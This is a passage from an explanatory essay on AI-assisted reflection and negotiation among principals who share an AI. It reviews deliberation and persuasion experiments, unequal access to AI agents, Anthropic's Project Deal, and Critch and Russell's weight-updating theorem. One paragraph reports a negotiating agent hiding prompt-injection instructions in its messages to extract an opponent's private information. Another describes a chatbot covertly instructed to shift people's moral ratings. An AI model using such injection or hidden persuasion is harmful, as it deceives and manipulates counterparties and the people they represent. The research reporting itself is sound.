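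An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak, but neither changed their position on the policy. In both experiments, people argued better or felt better about their opponents but still wanted the same things. Among the principals of a shared AI, such effects could make negotiation easier without changing anyone's position.

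AI-guided reflection can also change people's opinions no more than other methods do. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared it with a static alternative and a control condition, all three followed by group discussion. Over the whole study, participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 respectively on the study's scale, and chance could easily explain the differences. The researchers take this as reassurance that the AI did not steer people. It is equally a sign that the AI prompted no extra reconsideration, and the scores do not measure whether participants ended up with better reasons for their beliefs.

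AI moved opinions more clearly in an experiment where it supplied the counterarguments. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 people in the US to argue for or against their own view on a political issue. Most debated or discussed the issue with a chatbot, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people defending their own view, those who faced a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the opposing view than the essay writers did. Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot made no detectable difference to opinions, and it left them worse at seeing the other side's perspective in the moment than those who did the same exercise alone.

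Psychologists have long thought that people change their minds more durably when they come up with the arguments themselves, which is why teachers ask students to defend positions they reject. In Zhu and colleagues' study, however, the larger immediate change came when the AI made the arguments. Participants who played devil's advocate did become slightly more likely to take other people's perspectives in general over the following two weeks, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the comparison with essay writers included only ten people in the essay group.

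### Do people end up closer together?

Work on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, provides evidence that AI can bring group members closer together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues studied 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those that human mediators wrote, and many changed their views and converged on a shared position. Tessler et al. report that AI mediation left groups less divided, while simply sharing opinions did not.

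In a demographically representative UK sample, separate groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. This is closer to the evidence needed for the forecast about late reflectors, since the groups had not talked to one another. But they had all used the same AI mediator, so the shared direction could have come from the strength of the arguments or from some tendency in the mediator's drafts.

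The mediator also affected how much weight each person's opinion received. At first it represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but after the round of critiques it gave minorities more than their share, although the groups had never voted on the weights. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that designers could set the weights deliberately by changing the voting rule.

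*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a review, reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not as something discussion should be organised to produce. If Volpe is right, a group could converge because the drafts kept steering it towards statements that nobody would reject, even though its members' reasons had not changed.

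Later work with groups has been less encouraging. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied 879 people who had to agree on how to divide money among charities, some with a language model as facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase consensus. Participants preferred having it and felt more included, but their participation did not improve. On some topics, the facilitator also changed where the money went. An AI facilitator could therefore change how principals divide a shared fund without bringing them closer to agreement.

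*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in a mediated discussion still have to read, write and come back as it develops. This would remove most of the work and help people who lack time. But people whose representatives deliberate for them may not have examined their own values, so the resulting positions are weak evidence of what they would think if they had.

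One-to-one conversations with AI show little sign of making people's views converge. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and six AI models, covering 65 policy questions, to earlier deliberative polls, which survey people before and after structured discussion. The average changes in opinion were somewhat associated with those in the polls, and noise in both datasets probably makes the association look weaker than it is. The polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The researchers found no evidence that the AI conversations did, though they had not planned this analysis in advance.

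People can shift in the same direction without converging. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants moved towards personal concerns, but neither their values nor the advice they wrote became detectably more alike. The same happened in the shared fund example, where the news about vaccines moved A and B by the same amount.

### Persuasion as a rival explanation

Suppose someone's score on a scale of attitudes to immigration goes from 7 to 4 after she talks to a chatbot. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that the same change could happen because she thought the question through again, because she was tired, or because she deferred to something that sounded authoritative.

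In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such changes. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that, without their knowledge, had been instructed to make them more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below. For other acts, they talked with a neutral chatbot about something unrelated to morality.

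Harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98, and mild ones rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations stayed about the same. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the results for stricter judgments. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, though Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. Even so, the direction of change depended on an instruction, and the same person could become stricter about one act and more lenient about another. By design, the instructions pushed every rating towards the other side of the midpoint, so ratings that began far apart moved closer together. Someone who saw only the before and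 after ratings could have mistaken this for convergence through reflection.

A much larger study of AI persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

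AI's advantage appears to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims in an ordinary conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved.

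People could hardly tell which claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people feeling they had learned a lot. People were also about as likely to think their partner had made things up whatever share of its claims was inaccurate. A principal could therefore sincerely report that an AI had taught it something and changed its mind, even if much of what the AI said was false.

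Persuasion and reflection can overlap. A person who changes her mind because an AI told her true things she had not known may have done what reflection requires. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's effect faded no faster than that of human persuaders, although they might have expected it to if people had evaluated its arguments less carefully. A changed view is therefore compatible with either persuasion or reflection, which is a reason to ask for other evidence, such as whether the person can explain the opposing case, or whether she would have moved the other way if the AI had argued the other side.

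Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even where everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its developers could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for. If A and B consult the same system and then agree, its developer may have influenced that agreement more than either of them knows.

### How long do changes last, and who gains most?

Several of these experiments measured people again later, at times ranging from the next task to ten months. The timing and the outcomes differ, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

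| Experiment | Measure | Immediate change | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal over social values | 0.31 to 0.43 scale points above the control group | Close to zero one task later |
| Kim and colleagues | Gap in warmth between the two parties | Down by about 11% after talking to an opponent who agreed | No detectable effect after at least four weeks |
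| Teng and colleagues | Harsh moral ratings, from 1 to 9 | Down from 7.48 to 6.98 | 6.81 after about two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | AI moved people by 12.9 points | 1.9 points remained after 5 to 10 months |

Teng and colleagues are the exception, and their sample is the smallest. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up 2,782 people and found that about a seventh of AI's effect remained, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a principal's move from 0.8 to 0.6 in the fund faded at that rate, its position would be back at about 0.77 within a year. A reopening held just after the AI conversation would record a revision that the principal would have mostly dropped a few months later. However, one short conversation is a poor model of months of deliberation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that real-world effects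 may depend on how often people talk to AI.

It is harder to say who gains most. The most direct evidence on prior knowledge also comes from the persuasion experiments, in which AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't measure how far each group moved in total. Even if people who knew less did move further, they may not have gained more. They may have learned more from the AI, or they may have had fewer facts with which to challenge it.

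AI help could still be most valuable to those with the fewest resources for reflection. Tessler and colleagues observe that people with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate ordinary public consultations, and that AI mediation could let many more people take part. But people benefit only if they accept the help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A principal that distrusts AI might therefore remain a late reflector even if it had the same tools as everyone else.

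## How unequal is access to AI help, and does stronger help win better terms?

Some principals will reflect late because they cannot get AI help, or because the help they can get is weaker than what their partners use. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) sorts such differences into availability, quality and quantity. The paper uses "agentic inequality" for the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow from differences in people's access to AI agents, or in the quality and number of their agents. Agents here are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The paper's examples come mostly from commerce, public services and politics, but the same three dimensions also apply to a principal that wants help examining its values.

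### Availability, quality and quantity

For an agent to be available to a principal, someone has to offer one, the law has to permit it, and there has to be infrastructure to run it. The principal must then be able to use the agent, which depends on price, language and digital skill. One of the coastal states in the fishery example might lawfully buy a capable system and find that it handles the state's official language badly, or that nobody in the fisheries ministry knows how to use it.

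Sharp and colleagues also distinguish access to a model from access to a working agent. A chatbot can answer a minister's questions about cod, but a system that reads thirty years of the state's quota decisions and reports the contradictions needs software built around the model, a connection to the archives, and someone with the expertise to deploy it. A few providers control most of that software. Other principals could use agents but choose not to, for ethical or practical reasons. A religious community that declines AI help may still be reflecting by older means, so figures on AI use can't be used to identify the late reflectors.

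An agent's quality covers its core intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition (how it tends to behave), and the outside tools and data it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because intelligence limits which hard tasks an agent can do and tools determine whether it can act or only advise. Reflection needs less action than commerce, but it still needs data. An adviser without the latest stock surveys cannot correct a state's false belief that the cod are recovering, however well it reasons.

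Helping someone reflect and bargaining for them call for different dispositions. Sharp and colleagues remark that an aggressive disposition can help an agent negotiate but make it worse at customer service. Similarly, a good adviser raises objections to its user's view, which a good negotiator would press on others. A user could therefore have an excellent negotiator and a poor adviser, or a single system that does one job well and the other badly.

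Quantity means how many agents a principal can run at once. A citizen with a free chatbot might spend an evening asking it about the ethics of fishing. A rich state could keep hundreds of agents busy for weeks. Some would build the strongest case for each rival position, others would check the state's position against its past decisions, and others would criticise their work. Neither could reach Rawls's ideal of weighing every relevant argument, but the state would weigh many more of them.

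OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. The newsletter describes such swarms as a way to turn computing power into performance, at least up to a point, and says most ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude have never seen agents behave like this.

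The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more sceptical. He reads the experiments so far as showing that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he concedes that the data are thin. Sharp and colleagues add that the returns depend on variety, because nearly identical agents produce overlapping outputs, while groups that differ in model, tools or assigned role can keep improving.

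These limits matter more for values than for mathematics. A swarm can try thousands of routes to a proof and keep one that checks out. No comparable check exists for the claim that fish matter for their own sake, so a thousand copies of one model may only restate one opinion, and Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. Extra agents should therefore help most with facts and consistency. The principal also has to read what its agents produce and make up its own mind, which takes human time that more agents can't replace. Even so, speed alone could decide who counts as an early reflector. If the principals reopen the shared target on a fixed date months away, a principal whose agents finish the research in a week has the rest of that time to think about it.

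### Free assistants and paid ones

Basic AI help is spreading quickly. Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far more than use of earlier, more technical AI tools, and they credit its ordinary-language interface. AI agents are spreading too. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes Meta's Muse, a free phone app that can search the internet, negotiate deals, complete purchases and make phone calls for its user.

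The strongest agents cost more. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French press report, says that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, run on its GPT-6 Astra model and are available only to subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans. Meta charges for use of Muse beyond a free allowance. This roughly matches the general pattern Sharp and colleagues expect, with broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

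Counting users would miss most of that inequality, because it treats someone who spends an hour with a free chatbot the same as someone who runs a hundred agents for a month. Sharp and colleagues say that researchers still lack robust ways to track disparities in agents' availability, quality and number. They suggest measuring how many people deploy agents in each income group and region, how far free agents trail premium ones on standard tasks, and how agents of different tiers fare against one another. Even these measures would reveal little about reflection, since someone who uses an assistant every day to write emails would count as well served even if she had never asked it about her values.

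Governments can directly affect the gap between states. Some already restrict exports of the chips that run advanced AI, and Sharp and colleagues think governments could do the same with software, selling foreign customers versions of an agent with weaker planning or less autonomy than the domestic one. If the buyer and seller were both principals of a shared AI, the seller would control the quality of the help the buyer used to examine its own values.

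Models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, offer a way round such control because anyone may download and adapt them. But users then have to supply the computers and engineers, and better-resourced principals have more of both. Renting access to a model over the internet avoids those costs but makes users dependent on the provider, which decides when to update the model, can limit what they do with it, and may not let them adapt it to private data. A principal halfway through a year of deliberation might find that the model advising it had changed. People with fewer alternatives rely more on their agents, as Sharp and colleagues point out, so they lose more from an interruption or a drop in quality.

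There is also a good case that agents could narrow existing gaps. Wealthy states and companies already employ economists, lawyers and policy analysts, so a cheap AI adviser would add little for them and much more for a village council that has never had such staff. Sharp and colleagues cite several firm-level studies in which generative AI raised the productivity of less experienced workers. They caution that people in those studies used AI as a tool, and that the effect might not hold when agents run whole processes by themselves.

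Whether free help is enough depends largely on whether stronger AI advisers keep improving people's reflection. Sharp and colleagues suggest that where gains from better models taper, a good-enough tier may serve most purposes even if the frontier stays ahead. This may be true of reflection, since once an adviser can find the main inconsistencies and the best-known counterarguments, a stronger one might add little. But the strongest adviser might instead find an argument that completely changes a person's view. Nobody has run an experiment that would distinguish these possibilities.

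Negotiation is different because an agent's performance depends on who it is negotiating with. A citizen whose adviser is good enough for her purposes loses nothing if her neighbour has a better one, but if the two send agents to bargain with each other, the gap between those agents matters. According to Sharp and colleagues, this direct competition and the ability to delegate at scale separate agents from earlier technologies.

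### Project Deal

The clearest test of unequal agents comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company set up in December 2025 among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting their owners. Afterwards people exchanged the goods in person, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

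Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, and only one determined which goods changed hands. In two of them, including the real one, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed. Because the people, goods and instructions were the same in all four, the random assignment isolates the effect of the model.

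People with Opus agents closed about 2.07 more deals than people with Haiku agents, a large gap given that the real market's 186 deals average about 5.4 per person. Among the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, the Opus price was $3.64 higher on average. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Using all 782 transactions, Anthropic estimated that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the $20.05 average price.

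Items that Opus agents offered were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Anthropic warns that agents chose their own deals, so the price estimates may overstate how well Opus haggled if it was better at finding promising buyers.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. These ratings are hard to interpret because, if the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a poor sale and a poor purchase would cancel out in the average even if people had recognised both.

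Before anyone knew which market was real, Anthropic's survey showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. Satisfaction with individual deals was also slightly higher with Opus, but that difference was within the range of chance too. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have seen the difference and not cared, because a few dollars on a used bicycle matters little to someone who enjoyed the game. Either way, participants who saw all four results did not reliably identify the market where they had done worse.

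Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more for their goods, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for those prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received, what buyers paid, or how likely an item was to sell.

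It matters whether the stronger agents' gains came at the expense of others. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, distinguishes agents that create value, transfer it from the other side, or destroy it through delay or by accepting deals worse than none. Opus's better prices were transfers, since every additional dollar to a seller came from a buyer. Its extra deals could have been new value or trades it won from people represented by Haiku. There is no sign of new value in the published totals. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. But one market is very little evidence.

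A negotiation over a shared AI could leave more room for creating value. Tomasik's welfarists and ecologists, for example, both do better if someone notices that they can remove the insects and keep the rest. A stronger agent on either side might find that compromise sooner, which would benefit both sides.

Project Deal was a pilot with considerable limits. The volunteers worked for the company whose models they were testing and traded with colleagues. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested. The most important limit for the principals of a shared AI is that the agents bargained over goods, which have prices, in a market where a buyer who disliked one offer could look for another. Principals who renegotiate a shared target usually have nobody else to turn to, so a weak negotiator could do them more harm. But they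 would probably also watch their agents and approve each concession, which Anthropic's volunteers could not do, and that could reduce the harm.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. Anthropic compares its results to a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and four others on how a model's size affects its bargaining. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites four works as early evidence of "predictable losses for the ill-equipped agent", but one of them, by Sharp and colleagues, is mostly conceptual, so there is little experimental evidence. The same authors leave open whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequalities people already live with, and think agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

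Strong agents may also win by cheating. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed a Massachusetts Institute of Technology competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations over things like job contracts and leases. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed the opposing agent to reveal private information, a technique known as prompt injection. This is a particular risk for a principal that reflects with an AI system and then has the same system negotiate. The system would know which demands the principal had begun to doubt, and the other side might be able to extract that.

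### Machine fluency

*Agentic Interactions* used an experimental marketplace to test whether two people with the same model do equally well.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), a paper from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, compared negotiations between people with negotiations in the same setting by agents that bought and sold on participants' behalf, following instructions the participants had written. If anything, the results varied more when agents bargained than when people bargained for themselves.

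The researchers also matched agents with different counterparts and found that an agent's results depended on who had written its instructions. The agents knew nothing about the writers, yet the writers' gender and personality predicted much of how well the agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. The paper defines "machine fluency" as the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues what its owner wants. People differed widely in this ability, and their individual traits predicted it.

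Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and research in which people's characteristics and prompting strategies do affect their agents' performance. Differences in study design may explain part of this tension. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions, so people had the same help in expressing their wishes, whereas participants in the Chicago experiment wrote their own instructions. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness. Sellers in Project Deal who named higher prices did receive more, so what people told their agents about their aims mattered.

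A second Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), looked more closely at what agents know about the people they serve. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' preferences matched their owners' on 61% of pairs of these books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation and reports that the agents traded well. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners.

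Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the results more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that, in the experiment, which had 201 participants, agents told to be ruthless scored 0.02 higher than agents that also had to make sure everyone went home with a book, while agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. But the score relied on Claude's ranking of the books, not the owner's, so an agent could score well by getting a book its owner did not much want.

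### Knowing what one wants and bargaining for it

These experiments suggest that a principal may gain one advantage from knowing better what it wants and a separate one from having an agent that is better at getting it. Project Deal gives a small example of the difference. An agent correctly worked out its owner's taste and negotiated the purchase of a snowboard, but he already had that exact one.

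The fund for nature and medicine shows how the two advantages combine. Suppose A wants 60 for nature and B, which has not reflected, asks for 20. Agents of equal strength settle halfway between the two positions, as equal weights would. If B has the stronger agent, suppose they settle three-quarters of the way from A's position to B's. That fraction is invented and can't be inferred from a market in used bicycles. Reflection could move B's position either to 0, further from A's, or to 50, closer to A's. The table gives nature's share in each case and its distance from what B would want after reflecting.

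| What B would want after reflecting | What B asks for | Agents of equal strength | B has the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 (has not reflected) | 40, which is 40 away | 30, which is 30 away |
| 0 | 0 (has reflected) | 30, which is 30 away | 15, which is 15 away |
| 50 | 20 (has not reflected) | 40, which is 10 away | 30, which is 20 away |
| 50 | 50 (has reflected) | 55, which is 5 away | 52.5, which is 2.5 away |

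If reflection would take B to 0, the advantages compound. Either one alone brings the split 10 units closer to what B would want, and together they bring it 25 units closer. The stronger agent moves the settlement by a fraction of the distance between the positions, so it gains more when B makes a larger demand.

If reflection would take B to 50, a stronger agent harms B until B has reflected, because it presses for 20 and doubles the outcome's distance from B's eventual ideal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* makes the related point that automation lets firms bargain in business relationships that were never worth negotiating one by one, so systematic errors spread along with the gains. A free agent that negotiates well could leave a late reflector worse off by the reflector's own later standards, if the agent arrives before the reflector has the time and help to examine its aims.

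The same principals will often have both advantages, because both depend on money and expertise. A state that can afford hundreds of agents to study its values can also afford a strong negotiator, and its staff will have more practice instructing both. Vaccaro sees AI negotiators as an opportunity for people who never had the time or money to hire a human one, but warns, according to Clubic, that they could widen inequalities in bargaining power if the wealthy get the best ones first. Machine fluency may connect the two advantages more directly, since people cannot clearly instruct an agent about aims they have not worked out.

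A principal might detect a weak negotiator by comparing its terms with those that others obtained, although Project Deal's participants did not reliably spot one even when they could see all four results. An unexamined position is harder to detect because the principal has no second result to compare. Its agent will have got most of what the principal asked for, so the principal will have no reason to be dissatisfied until it reflects on that position.

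## Can weights shift without anyone judging whose values are better?

A principal with better AI might win better terms from a weaker negotiator, or ask for extra weight because it has reflected more. Principals could also agree in advance on a rule that shifts their weights as events unfold. In 2017, Critch and Russell proved that principals who disagree about what will happen have reason to want such a rule. The weights follow the accuracy of each principal's predictions, so nobody has to judge whose values are better. But AI also helps people predict, so under this rule unequal access to AI could lead to unequal influence over the shared target.

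### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake they have not yet seen. The robot can cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, though neither cares about the colour.

An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27, and Bob expects 27 for the same reason. Before they see the cake, both prefer this plan to an even split.

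A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Bob the whole cake when r is below 1/3, gives it to Alice when r is above 2/3, and halves it in between. The colour could affect its choice only when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie, and even then one of them can expect no more than 20. To settle the bet, the robot needs weights that depend on what it sees.

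### Why the weights must move

The theorem applies to any AI that takes a series of actions and makes observations along the way. A policy is a complete plan for what the AI will do after every possible history. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's, where each principal works out its expectation from its own beliefs. With two principals, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, at every step, the AI chooses the action x that maximises

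w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | o, a, x]

Here o is everything the AI has observed so far, and a is the list of actions it has taken. E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] is the utility principal 1 would now expect from action x. P₁(o | a) is the probability of those observations given those actions under principal 1's prior, meaning its beliefs at the time of the agreement. The policy therefore multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability of the observations, given the AI's actions, under that principal's prior. Dividing both results by their sum makes the new weights add up to 1.

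If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Her weight is now above the 2/3 threshold, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

To prove the theorem, Critch and Russell turn the two principals' decision problems into one. The AI can pick a policy at random at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer the principals form a convex shape, one without dents. Every point on its outer edge maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations, w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. The single problem involves an imaginary hidden coin that lands heads with probability w₁. The world works as principal 1 believes and the correct goal is U₁ if the coin lands heads, and the same is true of principal 2 if it lands tails. For any policy, the expected utility of an agent that cannot see the coin equals the weighted sum. A Pareto-optimal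 policy for the two principals is therefore optimal for a single agent facing this problem. The agent learns about the coin by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. After action a and observation o, its probability of heads is proportional to w₁ × P₁(o | a), which is principal 1's new weight.

If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights never change. The result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum, which Critch and Russell derive as a special case.

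The theorem does not set the starting weights, so the principals still have to bargain over them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of this work, points out that a policy of serving player 1 and ignoring player 2 is also Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would agree to it.

### Better forecasts bring more weight

Suppose A and B, who share the fund for nature and medicine, adopt this rule with equal starting weights. Over a year the AI observes ten independent events that have no bearing on the fund, such as whether it rains on a given day in each of ten distant cities. Each event has a true chance of 0.8. A has a good AI forecaster and predicts a 0.8 chance for each, while B has a weaker one and predicts 0.6.

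Eight of the events occur. The probability of that sequence was 0.8⁸ × 0.2² under A's prior and 0.6⁸ × 0.4² under B's. The first number is about 2.5 times the second, so A's weight rises from 0.50 to 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. With A's position at 0.6 and B's at 0.2, nature's share of the fund rises from 40 to 48.6. The table shows the other possible results.

| Events that occur | A's new weight | Nature's share | True chance | Chance by B's forecast |
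|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 57.9 | 11% | 1% |
| 9 | 0.87 | 54.8 | 27% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 48.6 | 30% | 12% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 39.3 | 20% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.26 | 30.4 | 9% | 25% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.12 or less | 24.7 or less | 3% | 37% |

A's forecasts are exactly right, but A still loses weight whenever seven or fewer events occur, which happens about a third of the time. Luck matters less over more events. If 40 of 50 events occur, the ratio is about 97 and A's weight is 0.99. A then has almost sole control of the fund, although neither principal has changed its values and nobody has examined them.

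B loses influence here only because its AI is worse. If B had the same forecaster and also said 0.8, the weights would stay equal no matter how many events occurred.

### Forecasting skill and good values

A's accurate weather predictions are no evidence of how much money forests should get. A principal with cruel aims and an excellent forecaster would gain weight just as quickly. Critch calls the result "a little counterintuitive" because the AI comes both to rely more on the better predictor's beliefs and to do more to satisfy that player's wishes. This happens because the other player staked some influence on a prediction that failed.

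Critch also considers reading the weights as beliefs about morality. The hidden coin would then determine both how the world works and which utility function the AI ought to pursue, so evidence about the world would also be evidence about what is right. He finds this unnatural because the coin is a fiction needed for the proof, and he notes that mixing "is" and "ought" is often considered an error. But he suggests that a person who implicitly weighed several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. The principals of a shared AI could make the same mistake if they took A's rising weight as a sign that A had been right about nature.

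The theorem also assumes that utility functions never change. If A revises its values a year into the agreement, the AI keeps maximising U₁, the utility function A had when it signed, and A gains no weight by having reflected. A state whose AI corrects its false belief about cod stocks before the agreement starts with a better prior and can expect to gain weight. But if the AI convinces the state that fish matter for their own sake, the state's predictions don't improve. The theorem therefore gives a reason to reward the more accurate beliefs that AI-assisted reflection produces, but not changes in ultimate values.

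### Sharing information before betting

Critch and Russell assume that the principals' priors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on. They also assume that the two still disagree after learning what they can from their disagreement. Unequal AI help often breaks this assumption. If B learned that A's estimate of 0.8 came from a forecaster with a much better record, B would probably move towards 0.8, leaving the two little to bet on.

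The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior must agree once their updated probabilities are common knowledge. If two people still disagree at that point, they must have started from different priors or departed from Bayes' rule. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) makes the related point that people with the same information may hold different beliefs. Disclosure therefore need not end a disagreement, but it would show whether A and B disagree about the world or only have different software.

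Critch and Russell suggest that later work should help principals share information, perhaps in exchange for adjusted weights. In Critch's example, if Alice knows that Bob has observed things she has not, she might give up some control over the machine in return for what he knows. In the fund, B might offer A 0.05 of its weight, a figure invented here for illustration, for access to A's forecaster. Nature's share would rise from 40 to 42, and because both would then forecast 0.8, no later event would move the weights. Without the forecaster, B's weight would fall to 0.29 if eight events occurred. B loses weight in both cases because its AI is weaker, but if it trades for the forecaster, it knows in advance how much it will lose.

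That price would be hard to set, because B has to value the forecasts before seeing them. Critch proposes that each player state its beliefs as a function of the other's, so that a procedure could find a pair of beliefs that both would keep. He leaves open what to do when several such pairs exist.

Principals may need to exchange information even when their forecasts agree. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each assumes the other drew a black ball, so someone who drew white says odd and someone who drew black says even. If both say odd, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. This problem has been called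 "complementary ignorance" (*Bayesian social aggregation*, 2024). Two principals whose AI advisers have seen different data could likewise agree on a forecast that neither would accept after exchanging information.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

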